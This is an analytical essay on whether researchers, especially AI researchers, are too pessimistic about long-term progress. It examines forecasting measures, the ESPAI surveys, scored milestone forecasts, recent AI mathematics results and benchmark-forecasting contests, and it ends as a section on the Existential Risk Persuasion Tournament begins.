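# Are researchers too pessimistic about long-term progress in their own field?

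## The claim and how it can be tested

A common view is that researchers predict the next few years of their field well, but expect more distant advances later than they actually arrive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of artificial intelligence, states bluntly that leading researchers "consistently underestimate progress in their own field". The opposite complaint, that researchers are overconfident, is just as common. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) writes that AI has alternated since the 1950s between periods of confident predictions and heavy investment and periods of disappointment and funding cuts. She attributes the overconfidence to four fallacies common among AI researchers. Real examples support both views, so examples alone cannot settle the question.

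The claim has three parts: researchers' forecasts are pessimistic, the error grows with the horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it is about), and the error is linked to being an insider. A forecast is pessimistic if an advance comes sooner, or progress is larger, than expected, and optimistic if the reverse happens, whether or not the advance is good. Some parts of the claim could be true without the others. Researchers might be equally pessimistic about next year and about the next thirty years. Or everybody might be pessimistic about distant advances, researchers no more than anyone else, which is what one would expect if the cause were a general habit of projecting compounding growth as a straight line. Much of the evidence in *The AI Risk Spectrum* concerns near-term progress, so it bears on the direction of the error, and it is in some tension with the idea that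 researchers judge the next few years well.

### Licklider, Amara and the effects of technology

This idea predates the current debate about AI. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the American computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider repeated what he called a modern maxim, that people expect too much of a single year and too little of five or ten. The best-known version is Amara's law, which holds that we overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* quotes both remarks and dates Amara's to 1978. But Ridley writes in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that nobody is sure when Amara first said it, and that colleagues suggest some time in the 1960s or 1970s.

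Both remarks differ somewhat from the claim at issue here. They describe people in general as too optimistic about the short run, whereas the claim is that researchers are roughly right about it. Amara was also talking about the effects of a technology on the world, while the claim is about advances in research.

That last difference matters because effects depend on much besides research. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a column on the economics behind the saying, attributes the short-run disappointment to friction, since a new product has to get through procurement, compatibility checks, staff training and users' settled habits. Its clearest example is digital music. MP3 compression solved the engineering problem of shrinking music files while keeping acceptable sound, but there were no licensing agreements or workable payment models for it, and the music industry took about two decades to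 reorganise around streaming. The same engineer's forecasts about compression and about the music business could therefore have had very different errors.

A test has to separate feasibility in a laboratory from adoption. The wording of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI conferences, is meant to do this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 round, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. The questions on human-level performance also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". This may not have been enough. The survey had separate questions on the automation of all tasks and the automation of all occupations, and the forecasts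 were about seventy years apart, though the two events look nearly the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one possibility they raise is that some respondents read the occupations question as being about adoption.

A mismatch of this kind can create a bias out of nothing. Suppose a researcher answers "2040", thinking of the year when most hospitals will use some tool, and a scorer marks the event as having happened in 2030, when a laboratory first demonstrates it. The forecast looks ten years pessimistic and may have been exactly right. The judgement that an event has or has not happened, its resolution, has to use the event the forecaster had in mind. (The wording of a question can also move the answers when everyone agrees on the event.)

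### Four measures

The simplest measure of error is the wait ratio, which is the actual wait for an advance divided by the forecast wait. If someone in 2000 expects an advance in 2020 and it comes in 2012, the ratio is 12/20, or 0.6. A ratio below 1 means the forecast was pessimistic. The idea that errors grow with the horizon is ambiguous, because errors can grow in years without growing in proportion to the wait. An advance expected in 5 years that takes 3 also has a ratio of 0.6, although the error is 2 years rather than 8. A researcher with a ratio of 0.6 at every horizon is off by more years on distant advances, but is proportionally just as pessimistic about near ones. The claim that researchers get the next few years right but are too pessimistic about later ones holds only if ratios are close to 1 at short horizons and lower at long horizons.

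A forecaster usually has a range of dates in mind. If she gives an advance a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070, her median forecast is 2040. A group's median forecast is the middle answer among its members. If five researchers name 2030, 2034, 2040, 2060 and 2100, the median is 2040, while the average is about 2053 because the last answer is so late. An unbiased median forecast is too late half the time, so a single advance that arrives early is very weak evidence of bias.

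Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If researchers give each of twenty advances a 30% chance of arriving by some date, six should arrive. If nine do, the forecasts were too pessimistic. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who will win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the others, and one of the front-runners wins. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her front-runners won rather than one in ten, but her forecast is more useful.

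Forecasters with that kind of knowledge get better Brier scores. The score goes back to a paper on weather forecasts, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On the cardinals, the uninformative forecaster scores 0.0099 and the informed one about 0.0085.

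The Brier score has two weaknesses for this question. It doesn't distinguish optimism from pessimism. An optimistic forecast of 70% for an advance that fails to come and a pessimistic forecast of 30% for one that does come both score 0.49. The score also depends on how common the events are. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster who knows only the base rate *b* expects a score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Few major advances arrive within any one year, and more arrive within ten, so scores could get worse at longer horizons even if forecasters were unbiased.

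### Why early arrivals mislead

A harder problem is that the results depend on when the forecasts are scored. Suppose that in 2000 a researcher names ten advances and gives 2020 as the median forecast for each. Suppose the forecasts are fair, and the advances take 4, 7, 9, 13, 18, 22, 27, 35, 48 and 66 years to arrive, so that five take less than twenty years and five take more.

| Year of scoring | Advances that have arrived | Of these, earlier than forecast | Middle wait ratio among arrivals |
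|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 2020 | 5 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 2030 | 7 | 5 | 0.65 |
| 2050 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 2070 | 10 | 5 | 1.00 |

In 2010 every resolved forecast must look pessimistic, because any advance that will arrive later than forecast has not arrived yet. The absence of these advances from the data is called censoring. It can also make error appear to grow with the forecast horizon. Ten years after the forecasts were made, a resolved 5-year forecast can have any wait ratio (actual wait divided by forecast wait) up to 2, while a resolved 20-year forecast can have a ratio of at most 0.5. A plot of resolved forecasts by horizon will therefore show more pessimism at longer horizons even if all the forecasters were unbiased.

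Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated the effect with a simulated forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 random events. The forecaster's probabilities looked systematically too low when scored before all the deadlines had passed, but were perfectly calibrated when scored afterwards. Lehmann then looked for the effect on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, using 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines still in the future, and had resolved because the event came early. Including them raised the observed frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. That shift is small, but it came from under 2% of the questions. The share would be far larger in a collection made up mostly of twenty-year forecasts.

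Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, prove that scorers with a fixed cut-off date can still rank forecasts of the median fairly, but that no method can do this for forecasts of the mean. For example, if the last of the ten advances had taken 166 years instead of 66, the median wait would still be 20 years, but the mean would rise from 25 years to 35, and nobody looking in 2050 could know whether the last advance would take 66 or 166 years.

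### Counting all the forecasts

A fairer test does not require waiting until 2070. For each advance, the researcher gave a probability that it would arrive by the scoring date. The test adds up these probabilities and compares the sum with the number of advances that had arrived by then. Advances that have not happened count too, since their probabilities are in the sum. Medical statisticians use the same comparison to check predictions of patients' risk. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* describes it as mean calibration, which can be expressed as a ratio of observed to expected events.

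A median date alone doesn't show how many advances a researcher expected by an earlier year. The researcher in the example gave each of ten advances a 50% chance of arriving by 2020. If she thought each advance had the same chance of arriving in any year, given that it had not yet arrived, that implies a 29% chance by 2010. She then expected 2.9 arrivals by 2010, and three happened, so her forecasts don't look pessimistic. But she might have thought that almost nothing would arrive in the first decade, and given each advance a 5% chance by 2010. In that case she expected half an arrival, and the three that happened are evidence of pessimism. Scorers who have only medians must assume how the probability is spread over the years, as Lehmann suggests for old earthquake forecasts, though he thinks it better to collect a probability for each year from the start.

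Including unresolved questions can reverse the result of this test. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon found 41 questions asking for the date of some AI development. Seven had resolved, six of them early, which looks like strong evidence of pessimism when the other 34 are left out. Forecasters had given eleven of the 41 at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the analysis. Even taking the lowest probability in each of Dillon's bands, they expected nearly six of those eleven to resolve, and four did. Of the other thirty, each given less than 25%, three resolved, which is hard to interpret without knowing whether the forecasters had said 1% or 20%. Dillon also examined 41 yes-or-no questions, all with horizons under a year. The middle forecasts added up to about 17.5 developments, and 11 occurred. The forecasters were volunteers on a website,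 not a sample of AI researchers, so the result is some evidence of short-range optimism among people who follow AI but no evidence about the researchers themselves.

### Linked milestones

Dillon calculated that a shortfall as large as 11 against 17.5 would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time, but warned against taking that figure at face value. It holds only if the questions are independent, and AI milestones are not. A single improvement in language models can bring forward milestones in translation, essay-writing and programming together, and a slowdown can delay all of them. A forecaster who fails to anticipate the improvement will therefore be wrong on many questions in the same direction.

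Medical researchers have a formula for this, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* explains that the uncertainty in a result (its variance) grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *n* is the number of observations in a cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Dividing *n* by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent observations. Ten milestones with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or fewer than two, independent observations. Even at a correlation of 0.1, Dillon's 41 questions would count as about eight. Nobody knows the true correlation among AI milestones, so these figures only illustrate how much correlation can reduce the number of independent observations.

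Forecasts from different fields and starting dates test the claim better than more milestones from the same field over the same years, which would add little. Paleka and colleagues recommend something similar for testing AI forecasters. They suggest using several separate periods and varying the dates of both the forecasts and the outcomes, so that one large event, such as an election or a pandemic, cannot determine the whole result.

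### What would count for and against the claim

Testing whether pessimism is specific to insiders requires comparing them with outsiders, and the result could go either way. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, so its experts should, if anything, be too optimistic. It is also unclear whether pessimism grows with the time horizon. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a study of Metaculus and a similar site, PredictionBook, found that forecasters overestimated the chance of events happening, and more so at longer horizons. The study covered events of every kind, few of them research advances, but it shows that a longer horizon does not automatically make people pessimistic.

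| Part of the claim | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | In several fields, more advances arrive by a fixed date than researchers' stated probabilities add up to | The number of arrivals matches the sum or falls below it |
| Growth with horizon | Wait ratios near 1 for short horizons and clearly lower for long ones, after enough time for late arrivals to show | Similar ratios at every horizon, or ratios that rise with distance |
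| Tie to insiders | On the same questions at the same time, researchers are more pessimistic than well-informed outsiders | Both groups err alike, or researchers are the more optimistic |

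## Surveys of AI researchers compared with later events

AI researchers have predicted when AI would reach various milestones since the 1950s, and their best-known predictions were far too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a wait ratio (actual wait divided by forecast wait) of 4. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

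Researchers' reputation for optimism rests largely on statements like these, but people who make bold public statements are not a random sample of their profession. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States when they expected human-level AI. That was about ten times the number of people known to have made public predictions of it before 1980. Most of the 67 did not expect it by 2014, and they were right. Some later collections of old forecasts entered Michie's whole survey as a single prediction, which gives 67 answers the same weight as one remark by Simon. The famous forecasts of the period were too optimistic by decades, but the typical researcher was much more cautious. The most cautious of Michie's respondents expected to wait more than fifty years, and whether they were too pessimistic depends on what one counts as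 human-level.

### Who answered, and how AI Impacts pooled the answers

A survey avoids this problem if it starts from a list of researchers instead of a list of statements, as ESPAI does with conference authors. For the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. In summer 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences, and 738 replied. In October 2023, it added four more venues and reached about 18,500 working addresses, and 2,778 people replied. AI Impacts reports 1,580 respondents for the December 2024 round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

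Response rates were 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023, so non-respondents could have changed the results. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers tried to limit this bias by sending a vague invitation that didn't mention risk, paying respondents, and sending repeated reminders. Some skew remained. In 2023, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents. That matters a little here, because some people in industry see new models first. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did expected human-level AI about eleven years sooner than other respondents. A fully representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

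Every ESPAI round included a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent also made forecasts for a few narrower milestones from a list of 32, which grew to 39 in 2023. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought an advance had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve of rising probability to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The median forecasts below are these pooled dates unless otherwise noted.

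Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a related survey in 2019. They invited 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 took part. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they report a pooled 50% chance that by 2060 machines will be able to do almost everything people currently do. They also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the shift may have been chance.

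### Thirteen years in one year

| ESPAI round | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | Wait for the 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 years |

For six years the HLMI date hardly moved. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first gave the 2022 date as 2059, and small corrections to the code and data later made it 2060. A stable date is what one would expect from forecasters who had met with no great surprises, good or bad. Then, in little more than a year, it fell by thirteen years. (The date for automating every occupation, which has always been much later, fell by 48.)

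Inviting researchers from more venues doesn't explain the drop. Respondents from the four new venues gave HLMI dates within a few months of those from the original two. Grace and colleagues also compared the people who had named years in the two rounds, and the shift was far too large to be sampling noise.

Judged by the 2023 survey, the 2022 respondents were much too pessimistic. But the 2023 answers are also forecasts, and those respondents may have overreacted to an eventful year. HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can yet compute a wait ratio for any of these answers. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers became much more optimistic about the next few decades but slightly more cautious about the next few years. In 2016 they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and in 2023 they gave it the same chance by 2027.

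The respondents' own estimates of progress in 2023 hint that even 2047 was too late. They estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues extended each answer in a straight line, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with the 24 years respondents gave when asked about HLMI directly. For most respondents, a straight line gives too late a date, because 60% thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% thought it slower. The comparison is loose, though, because HLMI requires machines to do everything, and the last few tasks could delay it long after most areas had reached human level.

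The surveys provide little evidence on whether being an insider makes researchers pessimistic, because every respondent was an insider. If immersion in a field did make people pessimistic, one might expect those who had spent longest in it to give later dates, but in 2016 neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a researcher's HLMI date. Forecasts varied far more with where researchers had studied. Grace and colleagues found a pooled forecast of 30 years until HLMI among those who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years among those who took it in North America, although both groups published at the same conferences.

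### The 2016 milestones

The narrower milestones are more useful because many of them have now happened. The table lists 16 of the 32 from 2016, chosen because they are the easiest to date or are clear examples of milestones that arrived late. The ratios count time from the middle of 2016. Where no success is known, the table gives the lowest ratio still possible as of December 2026.

| Forecast wait (years) | Milestone | Forecast year | Year AI reached it | Wait ratio |
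|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 10** | | | | |
| 3.0 | Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | None known | Over 3.4 |
| 3.6 | Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 0.9 |
| 5.6 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | None known | Over 1.8 |
| 6.0 | Beat the best StarCraft II players, seeing only the screen | 2022 | None known | Over 1.7 |
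| 7.8 | Transcribe noisy, accented speech as well as a person | 2024 | 2022 | 0.8 |
| 8.0 | Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | 0.8 |
| 8.2 | Write simple Python code | 2024 | 2021 | 0.6 |
| 8.4 | Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | None known | Over 1.2 |
| 9.6 | Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 0.7 |
| **10 to 20** | | | | |
| 10.0 | Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | By February 2023 | Under 0.7 |
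| 11.6 | Turn a short video into one from a new angle | 2028 | By February 2023 | Under 0.6 |
| 16.6 | Translate a newly found language from one bilingual text | 2033 | None known | Over 0.6 |
| 17.6 | Win at Go after only as many games as a human champion | 2034 | None known | Over 0.5 |
| **Over 20** | | | | |
| 33.0 | Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | None known | Over 0.3 |
| 33.8 | Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | 0.3 |
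| 43.4 | Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026 | 0.2 |

Other accounts give different years for the bestselling novel. The pooled answer in the original paper is 33 years, or 2049. The half of respondents who named years gave a median answer of 30 years, or 2046.

Several of the dates are debatable. The poker date is for Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player games in 2019. The others are for language and speech models: Codex for Python in 2021, Whisper for transcription in 2022, and GPT-4 for translation and essays in March 2023. For the Putnam, an undergraduate math contest whose median score is often close to zero, DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the top human score was 90. The date for publishable theorems relies on the loosest reading of the milestone, because the wording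 also requires the AI to come up with the theorems, and most of the famous results of 2026 settled questions that people had posed.

The late milestones are even harder to judge, because the survey asked what was feasible, and laboratories stop working on problems that no longer interest them. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players in 2019, and DeepMind then turned to other problems. Perhaps a determined team could have reached the StarCraft milestone in 2021. Lack of interest doesn't explain the delay in folding laundry, however. Robotics companies have worked hard on it, and the robots they had shown by late 2024 were still much slower than a shop worker.

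### Levermore's scoring

Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored all 32 milestones in February 2023. He used the answers of respondents who had named years to estimate the probability they had given each milestone of being feasible by early 2022, then checked whether anyone had publicly achieved it by the time he was writing. By his estimate they expected about nine milestones, and he judged that ten had been achieved. The Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome) was 0.21.

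His most informative test was to shift all the dates and score the forecasts again. If the researchers had been consistently too pessimistic, their forecasts would have scored better with earlier dates. Instead, dividing every wait by 1.5 raised the Brier score, where lower is better, to 0.29. Multiplying every wait by 1.5 raised it to about 0.26, and shifts by a factor of only 1.2 in either direction also made it worse. As of early 2023, the 2016 forecasts showed no general lean towards late or early dates.

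The score of 0.21 is less impressive than it looks. Ten of the 32 milestones (31%) were met, and a forecaster who gave each one a 31% chance would have scored 0.215, though nobody knew that figure in 2016. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random, which gave a score of 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which milestones would come first. He thought they had underestimated AI's progress in writing text and code and overestimated it in games and robotics.

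There are two reasons to think Levermore's test understated the researchers' pessimism. First, deciding which milestones had been met was partly a matter of judgement, and his own 90% range for the number met was 7 to 15. He counted the Atari milestone as unmet, for example, although in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual test. Second, he used only the answers from people who named years, and they tend to give earlier dates than people who give probabilities for fixed years. Respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of composing a Top 40 song typically said ten years, but those asked for its chance within ten years typically said 27.5%. Including the probability answers would have made the 2016 forecasts look more pessimistic.

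### Does the error grow with the horizon?

The calculation below also splits Levermore's list by horizon. It estimates each milestone's chance of being met by early 2022 by interpolating linearly between the 10%, 50% and 90% years he lists. Adding these chances within each group gives the number of milestones the researchers expected to be met by then. The sum includes unmet milestones, so censoring doesn't distort the comparison.

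| Forecast wait | Milestones | Arrivals expected | Arrivals Levermore counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 18 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 10 to 20 years | 11 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Over 20 years | 3 | 0.15 | 0 |

Researchers' forecasts for the nearest milestones were almost exactly right. In the middle group, three milestones arrived instead of the predicted one or two, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in five. The three most distant milestones couldn't provide evidence either way, because researchers gave each only about a 5% chance of arriving so soon. Levermore himself warned that accuracy on near questions might be little evidence of accuracy on distant ones.

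Two of the three distant milestones have since been reached, the Putnam and (with the reservation above) publishable theorems. The same researchers' forecasts implied an expected total of about 0.3 by the end of 2026. If the three milestones were independent, those forecasts would put the chance of reaching two or more by then at about 2.5%. But the Putnam and publishable theorems are both mathematics, and a system that can do one has much of what it needs to do the other. If the two were always reached together, the chance would be about 7%, which is only suggestive evidence that the researchers were too pessimistic.

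The nearest group still shows no pessimism. By the end of 2026 the researchers expected about 13 of its 18 milestones. Nine have clearly happened: the seven on Levermore's list, plus translation and essays. Four have not, as far as anyone knows, and the other five, such as telephone banking without annoying the customers, depend on how strictly one reads them. So the total is somewhere between 9 and 14. (In the middle group too many of the judgements are contested for a fair count. It is hard to say, for instance, whether an AI imitation of Taylor Swift would fool experienced listeners.)

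Forecasts that are about right in the short run and too late in the long run are what we would expect if the claim were true, but regression to the mean also explains them. Any forecast contains some error. A milestone gets the longest forecast in a list partly because it is hard and partly because researchers have overestimated how hard it is, while another gets the shortest partly because they have underestimated it. The longest forecasts will therefore tend to prove too long and the shortest too short, even if researchers have no bias about distant events. The 2016 list fits this explanation well, as Angry Birds had the shortest forecast and has the highest wait ratio in the table, while publishable theorems had the longest forecast and have the lowest ratio.

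The milestones' subject matter also varied with their horizon. Two of the three distant milestones were mathematical, while the clearest late arrivals, laundry and LEGO, were manual tasks. Researchers in 2016 may have overestimated how hard abstract reasoning is for machines and underestimated how hard it is to handle cloth. If asked about a manual task thirty years away, they might well have been too optimistic. The 2016 survey included no such task, so it can't show whether the errors came from horizon or subject matter.

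### What ChatGPT overtook

The 2022 survey closed on 3 August. Less than four months later, on 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website that could write passable essays and answer open-ended questions on almost any subject.

Some of the 2022 answers were already out of date when respondents gave them. Their pooled date for simple Python code was about 2027, although Codex had been writing such code since 2021. Respondents either misjudged what AI could already do or read the question very strictly. AI Impacts keeps every milestone in the survey, even those it thinks AI has already passed, and its fitted curves all begin on the day of the survey, so the pooled answer can never be "already". A wait ratio is meaningless for such milestones because there was no wait. These answers suggest that many researchers who publish at leading conferences, most of whom specialise in one area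 of the field, had not kept up with what the best systems could do. If so, part of their pessimism came from underestimating current AI rather than from how they imagine distant change.

The surprise of ChatGPT changed the HLMI forecast more than the near forecasts, even though ChatGPT bore directly on the near ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier, while the dates for the 32 narrow milestones moved one year earlier on average (21 moved earlier and 11 later). The revisions also matched what had surprised researchers quite closely. Among respondents who named years, the typical wait for an AI to write a bestseller fell by about six years, while the typical wait for publishable theorems did not fall.

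The 2023 respondents seem to have been pessimistic about the near future as well. They gave AI at least an even chance by 2028 of building a payment website from scratch and of fine-tuning a language model without help. Coding agents could do both by 2025. These are only two milestones, both in programming, where progress has been unusually fast, but they suggest that researchers' short-range forecasts can be unreliable as well as their long-range ones.

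### The mathematics case

In 2023 AI Impacts added seven milestones, including wiring a house, writing a machine-learning paper and solving a famous problem in mathematics. For the mathematics milestone, respondents estimated when an AI given a list of "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" could "solve one without more input from humans". The question's two examples of such lists were the Millennium Prize problems and a book of unsolved problems for the twenty-first century. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and people had solved one by 2023.

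The pooled answer in 2023 was 27 years, or about 2050, the longest forecast for any of the 39 tasks. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the answer in December 2024 was about 2054. The four-year shift may be noise, but the new respondents were no more optimistic than the earlier ones.

Seventeen months later, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported at the time in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao observed that the counterexample was very quick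 to verify and very unlikely to be found by blind search.

Results on three of the Millennium Prize problems followed. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October it released a computer-checked proof of half of another problem, the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof the next month. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

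Which of these resolves the question depends on how long-standing a problem must be and how much help counts as "input from humans", but the choice changes the wait ratio little. For the 2024 respondents, the ratio is 0.05 if Erdős's conjecture counts and just under 0.07 if the question resolves only with the Riemann hypothesis. For the 2023 respondents, it is about 0.1 either way. Even if the question required a completely unaided solution, and one came only at the end of 2027, the ratio for the 2024 respondents would be about 0.1.

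A thirty-year forecast that resolves within two years can't have a ratio much above 0.07, so the low ratio alone doesn't show that respondents were too pessimistic. The probability they gave to such an early arrival is a better measure. If they thought success equally likely in every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance by November 2026. An event with a 4% chance can happen, particularly on a list of 39 milestones, so one early success would prove little by itself.

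Luck is an unconvincing explanation because so many other problems were resolved at the same time. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the earlier record for a single year was four. So the researchers were wrong about how capable AI would become at mathematics in general, not just about when a particular proof would appear.

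However, the forecasts for the 32 problems all failed because of the same unexpected improvement in AI's mathematical ability. The mathematics case is therefore little more than one observation, though an extreme one, about whether researchers are pessimistic in general.

It is also weak evidence that the pessimism comes from being an insider. The respondents were insiders in AI but mostly not in mathematics, and people elsewhere were surprised too. Todd, who writes about AI and expected faster progress than most forecasters, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. The median expert on a panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to foresee it, in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called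 his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd says he was wrong because he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, which AI was already solving, and problems that need a new idea. Many of the researchers may have expected the same. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous decade. If AI had mostly found counterexamples, one could still defend Todd's earlier view, because a long search might find them without insight.

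## Forecasts of AI progress scored at fixed dates

ESPAI mostly asks researchers when something will happen. Other surveys fix the date and ask how far AI will have come by then, for example what the best score on a mathematics test will be on 30 June 2025. A scorer can mark every such forecast on that date, whether progress was slower or faster than expected, so censoring can't make the forecasters look pessimistic.

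A drawback of scoring forecasts at fixed dates is that errors are in percentage points instead of years. Ten points may be a month's progress or several years', depending on how fast scores are rising at the time, because scores on most tests follow an S-shaped curve. Comparing the forecast's target date with the date AI reached the forecast score converts the error into time.

### Steinhardt's contest

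In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and classification of images altered to fool the system. Forecasters on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate predictions, predicted the best score that would be achieved on each benchmark by 30 June of each of the next four years.

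| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had expected 31% on MATH in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so in less than a year AI had made nearly all the progress they thought would take almost four years. Steinhardt had found even their 52% forecast hard to believe.

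The MATH result came from Minerva, a model whose developers published it on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. The best score the day before was about 7%, which would have made the same forecasters look too optimistic. Scoring forecasts at a fixed date removes censoring, but luck still affects the result, especially when progress comes in jumps.

Steinhardt suspected, based only on casual conversations, that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. So in July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that he did well. The MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his middle estimate, and the MMLU score was somewhat above his middle estimate but well within his range. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did, while the Hypermind forecasters were again far too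 low on MMLU.

This is some of the best evidence that researchers can judge the near future well, although it covers only one researcher's forecasts on two benchmarks over one year. Steinhardt had also just seen the MATH score jump by 43 points, which would tend to make a forecaster less cautious. He attributed the improvement partly to effort, because experts think harder when they write down a probability distribution than when they talk casually, and partly to selection, because experts who volunteer forecasts may be better at making them.

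Prizes alone do not seem to prevent pessimism about benchmarks. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had also underestimated benchmark progress.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt's contest had no group of registered experts to compare with the forecasters, but a much larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), did. It brought together 80 experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects. From June to October they answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

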